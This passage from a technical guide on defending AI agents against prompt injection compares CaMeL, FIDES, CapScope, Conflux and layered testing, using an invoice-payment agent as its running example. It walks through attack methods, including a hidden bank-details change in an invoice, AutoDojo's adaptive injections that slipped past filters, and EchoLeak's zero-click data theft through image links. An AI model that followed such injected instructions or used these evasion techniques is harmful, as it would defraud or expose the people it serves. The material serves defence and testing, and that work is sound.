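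The same problem can arise when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three CaMeL agents the task of sending a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The instruction never reached the coordinating agent's planner, but that agent's program pasted the summary into a request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted and planned the extra email.

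Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its software prevents tool results from entering the instructions. They tested it with five models, using the AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents. For the cost in utility, the table also uses AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents:

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
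| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss of utility on AssetOpsBench, all five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| The same loss, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | 14.3 points |

These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the zeros in the last column are only modest evidence that CaMeL protects against attacks. CaMeL's restriction on the plan is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. CaMeL reduces utility less with stronger models, but the loss is still substantial.

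### FIDES labels the data

FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent adjust its plan as it works. Each piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Data that combines several sources takes the stricter label. A mix of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If the clerk and the buyer may read one file, and the clerk and the treasurer another, only the clerk may read a summary of both:

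{clerk, buyer} ∩ {clerk, treasurer} = {clerk}

FIDES applies two basic rules. A call with serious consequences must not depend on untrusted data, and a call that sends information must send it only to its permitted readers. A company can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

An ordinary agent would get stuck under these rules, because one supplier email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted values in named variables. The model might see only `#read_invoice_0.amount`, which it can pass to another tool without reading the value. An isolated model with no tools can answer questions about the hidden text. If its answer can only be yes or no, an attacker can do little to influence the agent, and the company may decide to let the agent act on it.

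On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded once the policy checks were on, with or without hidden variables. The variables mainly help the agent get more work done under those checks:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
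| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking result matters most for accounts payable. Many of the failed tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. A stronger model helped FIDES use the variables. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, compared with 8% more using GPT-4o. Someone who can see which tool calls the agent makes may still be able to infer secrets.

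Rules for individual arguments can block less work. Palumbo and colleagues compared such rules with the FIDES policy, running both in FORGE with AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent instead of the FIDES planner. The software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| | Attacks that took effect | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FIDES policy | 0.3% | 33.2% |
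| Rules for individual arguments | 0.2% | 62.5% |

The argument rules check whether the user asked for an action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. For invoice 1042, the company could require the payee to come from the purchase order but accept an amount from the invoice if it is within the order's unpaid balance.

These systems resemble mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets rules that users and programs can't change. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Their system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database, and uses rules about the flow of information between them to decide whether to block an action, allow it or ask the user. No attack succeeded in their tests, and SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But they measured task completion and attacks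 on different benchmarks, so the results don't show how much legitimate work the rules would block in the settings where they stopped attacks.

### CapScope sets a ceiling before opening the files

A coding agent has to read files that many people may have written, and it often needs permission to change them. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which fixes the agent's maximum permissions before the agent opens any of those files. A language model reads the user's request and the project's file names and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns that prediction into a fixed limit, and each sub-agent then gets a smaller set of permissions within it.

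In one example, a developer asks for a fix to failing tests. The test output contains a forged message with instructions to replace a signing key. The task needs permission to edit source code, so a single policy for the whole task would allow the change. CapScope blocks it because the sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit code, a permission reserved for the sub-agent that writes the fix.

Bouras and colleagues compared four settings, with 75 runs each:

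| Setting | Attack carried out | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary edits and commands. All three attacks that got past CapScope came through the instruction file `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded when a grant was too broad, or when injected text influenced which permissions a sub-agent received. The total permissions granted still couldn't exceed the ceiling.

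CapScope took more than twice as long as the agent with no added limits, partly because agents kept retrying calls it had refused. The tests used five small Python repairs and one model, so agents may lack needed permissions more often on larger projects. Bouras and colleagues also didn't test malicious file names, which the model reads before setting the ceiling.

### Conflux checks everyone who influenced the action

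Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) present in *Conflux*, uses permissions that people in the company already have. It allows an action only if every principal whose information influenced it has permission to take that action. If I is the set of those principals and P(u, a) means that principal u may take action a, the rule is:

P(u, a) must be true for every u in I.

Conflux refuses the action if I is empty or if it can't identify someone in it.

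In their main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report. Ben wrote the report. Ava chose the task and Ben supplied the value, so both influenced the update, and both need permission to make it. The table extends the example to other actions that Ben's report might lead the agent to propose:

| Proposed action | Does Ava have permission? | Does Ben? | Result |
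|---|---|---|---|
| Update the status | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Update the status after Ben has lost access | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete the record | Yes | No | Refused |
| Close the customer's account | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The last row shows a limit of the rule. A hidden instruction in Ben's report could cause the agent to close an account that Ava never mentioned. Conflux would allow the closure because Ben could have closed the account himself. Conflux prevents people from gaining authority through the agent, but not from misusing authority they already have. CaMeL would block this attack because Ben's report couldn't add a step to Ava's plan.

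For invoice 1042, the clerk and supplier 17 both influenced the proposed change of bank details. The clerk has permission to make the change but supplier 17 doesn't, so Conflux refuses it without needing to recognise the white line as an attack.

But Conflux would also refuse the legitimate payment. Supplier 17's invoice influences the agent's decision to propose 4,800 euros, and a supplier normally has no permission to propose payments in its customer's system. The company would have to grant supplier 17 that permission, limited to its own orders and their unpaid balances.

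The rule also makes the order of work important. Reading something by another person can only reduce what the agent may do, because that person must also have permission for the agent's actions. If Ava may take one action and Ben another, an agent that reads both their files first can't take either. It can take both if it reads Ava's file, carries out her action and then reads Ben's, but only if Ava's action doesn't need Ben's information. In accounts payable, a fresh context for each invoice would prevent one supplier's text from blocking work on another's invoice.

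### Why neither text nor permissions are enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a defence can't enforce this rule by examining only the text and the user's request. Suppose that in two cases an agent receives the same request from a clerk and reads the same note containing a new account number for supplier 17. In the first case, the company's treasurer, who has permission to change bank details, wrote the note. In the second, an attacker wrote it.

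A defence that sees only these words has the same information in both cases, so a fixed rule must allow the change in both or refuse it in both. The proof shows that a text-only defence can stop the attacker only by also blocking the treasurer. Making the decision partly random doesn't help, because the same text would have the same chance of approval in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the defence needs a reliable record of who wrote the note.

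The second proof shows why permissions alone can't determine what the agent should do. Suppose a clerk and everyone else involved may either propose payment of an invoice or put it on hold. On Monday the clerk asks the agent to propose payment, and on Tuesday to put the invoice on hold. The people, permissions and available actions are the same on both days, so software given only those facts can't determine which action the clerk wants. The model has to interpret the request, while separate software checks whether the chosen action is allowed.

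### When the guarantee holds

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux's rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent only under certain conditions. Every action with an outside effect must pass through the enforcement point. If the agent also has a direct connection to the database, the proof doesn't cover changes made that way. Conflux must also check current permissions as each action takes effect, much like commit-time authorisation.

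The hardest condition to meet is a complete record of everyone who influenced the agent. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the check won't take the attacker into account. An attacker may also influence the agent without writing anything it reads. For example, someone who controls a mail filter could hide supplier 17's warning that its mailbox has been hacked. The agent would then act on the remaining messages, and the record wouldn't include the person who hid the warning.

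A stolen account causes a similar problem. The attacker in the invoice example sent the email from supplier 17's real mailbox, so Conflux would record supplier 17 as the author. It would still refuse the change of bank details, but only because supplier 17 has no permission to make it. If the company let suppliers update their own bank details, the attacker would have that permission too.

A cautious record of influence can block legitimate work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording it in 351 constructed cases. Of these, 208 were tasks that an agent could complete safely, and 48 were cases that a weak defence would get wrong:

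| Who the system records | Average number recorded | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.0 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 8.6 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Only verified contributors | 3.1 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The second method refused about 17% of the safe tasks. Verified records avoided these refusals, but a company would need to maintain them across its mail, documents and databases. The comparison didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often a real agent would finish its work.

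The available AgentDojo runs covered only reading, so the agent never attempted the kind of change that Conflux is meant to control. The evidence for Conflux is therefore limited to a proof about its rule and checks on simplified models. Nobody has yet shown that it can protect a working payment agent without disrupting its normal work.

The proof also doesn't cover ordinary messages or temporary delegation. For example, Ava can't yet lend Ben permission for a single update. Permission to take an action doesn't make every amount or recipient safe, so Conflux needs separate rules for those.

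### Writing new policies or using existing permissions

Conflux could save a company from writing policies for every tool. CaMeL's policies are separate Python functions, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of connected services could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules together in a system such as Open Policy Agent, but someone still has to write them and update them when a tool changes.

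Some instructions don't fit a policy language. The clinical agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* had 56 instructions in eight sections, and four sections produced no Cedar rules because software would have had to judge the meaning of free text. Relationships between people and resources can also be hard to translate. The simple comparisons in *Brain API* could express less than a quarter of the authorisation policies its developers examined.

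Rules for individual tasks take the most work because they may change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to comment on one entry in an issue tracker. If the user then asks for a summary of that entry, the agent needs different permissions, but its context may already contain an attacker's text. Starting again with an empty context is safer but loses useful information. Rules for the invoice agent are easier to set, since the company can write the main ones once and take each morning's batch from its own records.

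Reusing existing permissions avoids much of this work, but also carries over any mistakes in them. If everyone in finance can change bank details, text from any of them could lead the agent to change those details. Existing permissions also rarely cover suppliers, customers and other outsiders, whose messages are the main reason to worry about prompt injection.

For accounts payable, a short set of company and department rules is the better starting point. The bank-details ban takes one line, and it works even if nobody knows who wrote the invoice. Conflux could be added later as a fifth layer, because it can only refuse calls that the other four allow. The company would first need to give each supplier permission to influence payments for its own orders, or the agent would stop paying invoices.

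## Testing the layers separately and together

The example company now has a model trained to ignore instructions in invoices, narrow permissions, rules at an enforcement point, and a clerk who approves payments. If a test attack fails, any of these may have stopped it. The company needs to know which one did, because a new model or a careless rule change could remove that protection without anyone noticing.

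### Compromise and consequence

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates two events that a single attack success rate combines. Compromise means that the model asks for something outside its task, such as a change to supplier 17's bank details. Consequence means that a service carries out the request. Let C be 1 if a request is outside the task and 0 if it isn't, and let E be 1 if the service executes the request and 0 if it doesn't. Harmful execution is then:

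H = C × E

Better training makes C less often 1. Narrower permissions do the same for E, but the model still makes the same bad requests.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, sorts attacks into four outcomes, according to which layer decided the result. For invoice 1042, they might be:

| Outcome | What happens | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model ignores the white line. | The model |
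| Partial execution | The model looks up supplier 17's record for the attacker, then stops. | The model |
| Interception | The model calls `update_supplier`, and the enforcement point refuses. | Software outside the model |
| Penetration | The bank details change. | Nothing stopped it |

An attack success rate counts only the last row. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also testing whether the system recovers without loss. As the paper points out, only recovery and refusals by outside software remain reliable once an attacker controls the model.

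### One request, four authorisation schemes

A language model may respond differently each time it reads the same attack. If a company tests a broad token in one run and a narrow token in another, the model might try to delete a file in the first run and only read it in the second. The narrow token would then look better than it is. Hagverdiyev avoids this problem with paired replay:

1. The model works on a task until it has read the attacker's text.
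2. The test software records the model's next request and freezes its action, resource and arguments.
3. The software submits that identical request under each authorisation scheme, resetting the simulated service to the same state each time.
4. If a scheme refuses, the model gets one more decision. The software can't pair this step, because the refusal changes what the model has read.

The study, from October 2026, used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted each scenario ten times. They made 2,054 requests outside their tasks:

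| Authorisation scheme | Harmful requests carried out | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | 1,649 | About 2 ms |
| Token limited to the task's actions and resources | 0 | About 2 ms |
| The same limits, with DPoP | 0 | 1.3–1.8 ms |
| The same limits, checked by Open Policy Agent | 0 | 14–24 ms |

The remaining 405 requests failed even with the broad token, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrower schemes. Without the broad token for comparison, the narrower schemes would have appeared to stop them.

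The limits on actions and resources had already prevented all the harm, so adding DPoP and the external policy engine prevented no more. DPoP protects against stolen tokens, and the attacks in this experiment didn't steal any. DPoP appeared faster only because the software checked the limits before the DPoP proof and could refuse many requests early. Open Policy Agent added roughly 12 to 22 milliseconds, which an accounts-payable clerk wouldn't notice.

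After a refusal under the plain narrow token, the models continued safely 86% of the time, meaning they either took a permitted action or stopped calling tools. Mistral 7B did so only 54% of the time. Nobody checked whether the models' final answers were correct or the tasks were complete.

Hagverdiyev also ran six AgentDojo tasks with one of the models. The attacker succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. The agent finished the user's task in only five of the broad-permission runs and six of the narrow ones, and in many runs it never reached the attacker's text. Even if all 24 narrow-permission runs had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 12%.

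In both experiments, the researchers wrote the permissions themselves. Software that enforces a correct list should refuse everything outside it, so the zeros mainly confirm that the software worked. Writing a correct list is harder than enforcing one. Noyan's classifier, for example, withheld a needed permission about one time in five. Even a correct list may not be enough. In an earlier pilot, an agent with narrow permissions paid a legitimate bill twice.

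### Attacks that learn from their failures

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence against text that its designers may have seen. *AutoDojo* writes new attacks for each defended agent. It starts with known attacks, ranked by how often they work. A language model uses the ranking to guess what kind of defence is running and write a new injection. AutoDojo tries the injection on the agent and adds the result to the ranking. After six rounds, it keeps the best new attack. AutoDojo receives only the number of times each attempt succeeded, which a criminal could find out by counting the payments that arrive.

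These are the attack success rates for an agent using GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three defences filter suspicious text out of tool results. DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan but uses a language model to judge departures from it. AutoDojo reached 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

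PIGuard, the filter that stripped the tagged block from the bill, failed when AutoDojo made the attack look like part of the bill. The new text listed a small verification fee and the attacker's account, with a notice that the payment destination had changed. None of its sentences looked like an instruction to an AI system, so PIGuard let them through, and the agent paid the attacker. The fraud with invoice 1042 works in much the same way.

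Attacks succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. With no defence, the fixed attack had an 87.5% success rate on these tasks with GPT-4o-mini, against 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds of task. With PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate was 54.2% on the vague tasks and 17.3% on those where the user specified everything. Only four AgentDojo tasks were this vague, so the exact rates are uncertain.

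The request "Process the morning's invoices" specifies the action, but the amounts and payees come from the documents. "Do whatever the suppliers ask" would be much more dangerous, and the company should not let clerks give the agent such requests.

The filters also removed text that the agents needed. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer legitimate tasks. Progent lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% or 36.7% without a defence, depending on the model. A company therefore can't assume that a defence's published utility will carry over to its own work.

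### What a defence would have allowed

With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, AutoDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence would score well on that test. The test can show whether a defence blocks harmful calls only if the model proposes some.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly by presenting the defence with calls that the agent never made. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires updating scheduled payment 7. *Ajar* also tests whether the defence would allow unnecessary calls, such as changing payment 6 to send money to an attacker or reading an unrelated file. It repeats some of these tests at different points in the task.

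The main score is leakage, the share of unnecessary calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm:

leakage = total weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of unnecessary calls tested

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. If the tests for invoice 1042 contain one of each, leakage is 1/28 (about 4%) for a defence that allows only the read and 27/28 (about 96%) for one that allows only the payment.

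Ajar generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model that writes the defence's rules or judges its calls:

| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
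| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |
| Allow every call to a necessary tool | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |

Permission Assistant uses a model to judge each call, AC4A writes access rules once per task, and Progent narrows its rules as it works. The differences in leakage among the first four defences are too small to rank them reliably. Progent and AC4A leak almost the same amount, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. Progent's leakage falls to 3.4% if the score counts every point in the task.

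The last row shows the danger of choosing tools without checking their arguments. Rules that specified the exact correct arguments, written with knowledge of the answers, had a leakage of only 0.2%. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed 27% of Sharma and colleagues' labels for whether a call is necessary. Ajar's rules determined the rest, so a company using this method should review the labels for its most serious actions.

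### Removing one layer at a time

A removal test switches off one layer and repeats the same attacks. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) used this test on a system for agents that run commands on a computer. Separation of duties means no one may both propose and approve a sensitive action. In Jing's system, a planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the records.

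| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple text-matching rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check that approved files haven't changed | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Utility fell because the policy gate allowed work in the temporary folder but the sandbox did not. Six of 54 legitimate tasks therefore passed the gate and then failed. A company could fix this by giving both layers the same list of permitted folders.

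The file check appears to have no effect in this table because the disguised attacks didn't alter files after approval. In a separate set of attacks that tampered with approved actions or their approvals, the check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. A removal test can therefore miss a layer's value if it leaves out the attacks that layer is meant to stop.

The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real one, five (7.6%) had an effect, but not the five the model had predicted. Removing the real sandbox let through 45 of 88 attacks that it had stopped. Running the attacks also exposed four programming faults that nobody had found by reviewing the design. One made two kinds of request always fail, which looked like stricter security. Another let the agent use an approval more than once.

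Some layers mainly help the agent complete the user's task. *AgentVisor* (2026), a defence that checks each tool call, prompts the agent to drop an injected request and continue with that task. Removing this correction step cut the share of tasks completed under indirect attack from 66.7% to 13.3%.

The result can also depend on the model. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents running simulated control rooms, the same set of guardrails reduced attack success by 16.7 percentage points on GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Those guardrails relied partly on a model to classify what the agents wrote. A company should therefore repeat its removal tests whenever it changes the model.

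Layers are usually measured by removing or isolating them. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that 16 of 19 layered defences were evaluated this way. But none of the evaluations in that sample reported how much of the traffic reaching the removed layer was malicious. This figure matters if a later layer refuses everything still undecided. Suppose a company removes a model that reviews doubtful invoices, and the software then refuses all of them. The number of successful attacks doesn't rise, so the model looks useless, even though it had been letting genuine invoices through.

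### Why failure rates do not multiply

Suppose attackers run 1,000 campaigns against agents like the example company's. Twenty campaigns sway the model, about the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 when attackers had up to 15 attempts. In eighteen of those, the attackers want something outside the agent's scope, such as a change of bank details, and the permissions stop them. In the other two, they want something within scope, such as payment of an inflated invoice that doesn't exceed the order's unpaid balance. An approver stops one of these, and the other succeeds.

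Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the same answer: 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001, or one success in 1,000. But attackers can find out what the agent is allowed to do and aim only for that:

| | Attackers with mixed goals | Attackers with only in-scope goals |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sway the model | 20 | 20 |
| Get past the permissions | 2 | 20 |
| Get past the approver | 1 | 10 |

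Ten campaigns now succeed, although none of the defences has changed. The 10% failure rate for permissions depended on what the first attackers wanted. The approver may also stop fewer requests, since an inflated invoice for a real order looks more ordinary than a new bank account. If the approver stopped only a quarter of these requests, 15 campaigns would succeed.

Failure rates may not multiply even if the attackers never adapt. For two layers that miss an attack with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss it:

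p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation, ρ, measures how far the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. Simple multiplication is correct only if ρ is zero.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of fixed rules and four language-model judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
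|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges tended to miss the same actions (ρ ≈ 0.43), so the second judge helped much less than its own accuracy suggests. On this evidence, a company with one automated reviewer would gain more from adding fixed rules than from adding a second reviewer.

Rules also need to cover the work the agent does. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection about cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but a stack that already had three judges caught nothing new. The tests also didn't include an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could look for actions that both the rules and the judges miss.

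How testers count requests for human review can also change the result. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate would have been 1.4% if reviewers had refused all 47 and 9.8% if they had refused none.

Wrongful refusals add up across layers as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks. Based on separate measurements, the combined system should have refused 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The November 2026 survey *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* still lists as an open question whether agents' protection layers fail independently enough for stacking them to give real assurance. The company therefore has to attack its complete system as well as each part.

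### A test plan for the invoice agent

The company should run its tests on a copy of the system, with invented suppliers and no real money. During one of Jing's removal tests, two attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file.

**Remove each layer in turn.** For each important attack, the company should decide in advance what ought to stop it when the usual defence is missing:

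| Layer switched off | Attack | What should still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's resistance | Call `update_supplier` with the attacker's account | The rule against changing bank details |
| The rule against changing bank details | The same call | The database, because the agent has no permission to edit that field |
| The enforcement point's payment-history check | Propose and release a second payment for invoice 1042 | The approval service, because the order has no unpaid balance |
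| The clerk's judgement, by approving every request | Release a payment to the attacker's account | The payment service, because the account differs from the verified record |
| None | Submit an inflated invoice within the order's unpaid balance | Only the clerk |

If an attack succeeds after the company removes one layer, that layer was the only protection against it. The company can then add another or accept the risk knowingly.

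*Parallax* (2026) assumes that the model is fully compromised and uses a script to send harmful tool calls straight to the enforcement software. This shows what the controls outside the model can do without help from the model's training. The test is quick enough to repeat after every rule change. The script should try altered arguments, reused approvals and calls in an unexpected order.

Approval needs its own test. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which an injected instruction sends private data and uses up the approval for a user's reply, so the system refuses the genuine reply. To test for this, the script should make a different call after the clerk approves a payment and before that payment is made.

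*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes progressively stronger attackers, from one that injects simple commands to a compromised model that tries every attack and floods the approver with requests. The invoice tests should cover the same range and adapt the attacks to the defences. They should also include human attackers, because people in earlier research found attacks that automated searches missed. Some attackers should know the company's rules and try only actions those rules permit. Since a model may respond differently each time, the company should repeat each test that uses one.

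A separate program should check whether each attack succeeded by comparing the payments and records with what the clerk authorised. It shouldn't rely on the defence's own classification, because if a faulty rule allowed an attack, the defence would class that attack as legitimate. Dongol notes that even a long series of failed attacks can't prove that none will work.

**Record what the defences cost.** The same tests should include ordinary invoices, genuine changes of bank details, and awkward cases such as part deliveries and credit notes. For each configuration, the company should record:

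- **False refusals:** the share of legitimate tasks that fail, and which layer refused them.
- **Reviewer load:** the number of requests each person receives, the time they take, and how many harmful ones they approve.
- **Delay:** the time added by software and, separately, the time spent waiting for people. An extra 20 milliseconds for a policy check matters little if the payment then waits two hours for a clerk.

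## Watching for harm done with permitted actions

Harm can still happen when every check on the invoice agent works as designed. Suppose a supplier bills for 100 hours of work but did only 80. If the order allows 100 hours, the invoice matches it, the payment stays within the unpaid balance, and the clerk has no reason to refuse. The company can find the fraud only by comparing the payment with something the supplier doesn't control, such as a site manager's record of hours.

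Data can also leave through a permitted channel, several allowed steps can together produce a forbidden result, and an agent's permissions can grow without anyone deciding to expand them.

### EchoLeak: data leaving through a permitted channel

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

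1. The attacker emails an employee. The hidden instructions read like a request to a human colleague, which gets them past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from answers but missed links written in a less common format.
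4. The employee's app loads the image automatically. It blocks unknown websites but allows a Microsoft Teams address that fetches other web pages on request. Teams contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

The employee didn't click on anything. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the app contacted only an approved address.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), which lists exploitation as "none". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. EchoLeak is still good evidence that such an attack can work on a real product.

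Nothing reliably limited where data could go once Copilot had read an outsider's email. Information-flow control could have prevented the leak by blocking Copilot from putting internal data in a web address when the email had influenced its output. An app that never loaded outside images automatically would also have stopped it. Giving Copilot access to fewer files would only have reduced the amount an attacker could steal.

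A log would at best have recorded the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The provider's servers sent the stolen data, so the request might not appear in the employee's browser or the company's device logs. A company that uses a hosted agent therefore needs the provider's logs as well.

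### Allowed steps that add up to a forbidden result

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent is reconciling supplier invoices for a user who has said that an outside auditor may receive totals but no individual entries. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note cause the agent to put the individual entries in a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the file's contents with the user's restriction.

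The November 2026 study that tested four approval screens also tested software that makes this connection. The software records which data each file came from. If the agent makes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file inherits the recorded history L of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Before a sensitive action, the software compares this history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when part of the history is missing. Hossain and colleagues then tested a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, using two small models:

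| | Forbidden effects, no gate | Forbidden effects, with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | Legitimate tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

In a separate test, the software identified 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. That fell to 16 when it kept no record of the accumulated state, and to 51 when its log was missing some events. With those events missing, blocking every unknown also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

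People had trouble with these cases too. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the consequence screen, the same number as with a plain log of events. One sentence about the consequence may not be enough to explain such a chain.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler version of the problem. An agent could share parts of a calendar, and each disclosure was allowed, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total of what had been shared prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Gemma-4 never went over the limit, even without a guard.

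This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case in a competitive multi-agent setting where a monitor of delegated authority missed harm done through an authorised action.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Even a guard that observes a whole run cannot detect some leaks. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free, but its replies must not depend on why the user is busy. If the user has an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers ten o'clock. If the user has a confidential job interview in the same slot, it offers eleven. Either offer is fine by itself because the user is free at both times, but the choice between them depends on why the user is busy.

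The rule against this compares two runs, t and t′:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here, low is the request and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive information the assistant can read. D keeps only the part of that information that the task may use, such as which slots are free. obs is what the assistant discloses, and α keeps the details of it that matter to the policy. In words, if two runs differ only in information the assistant may not use, it must disclose the same things in both.

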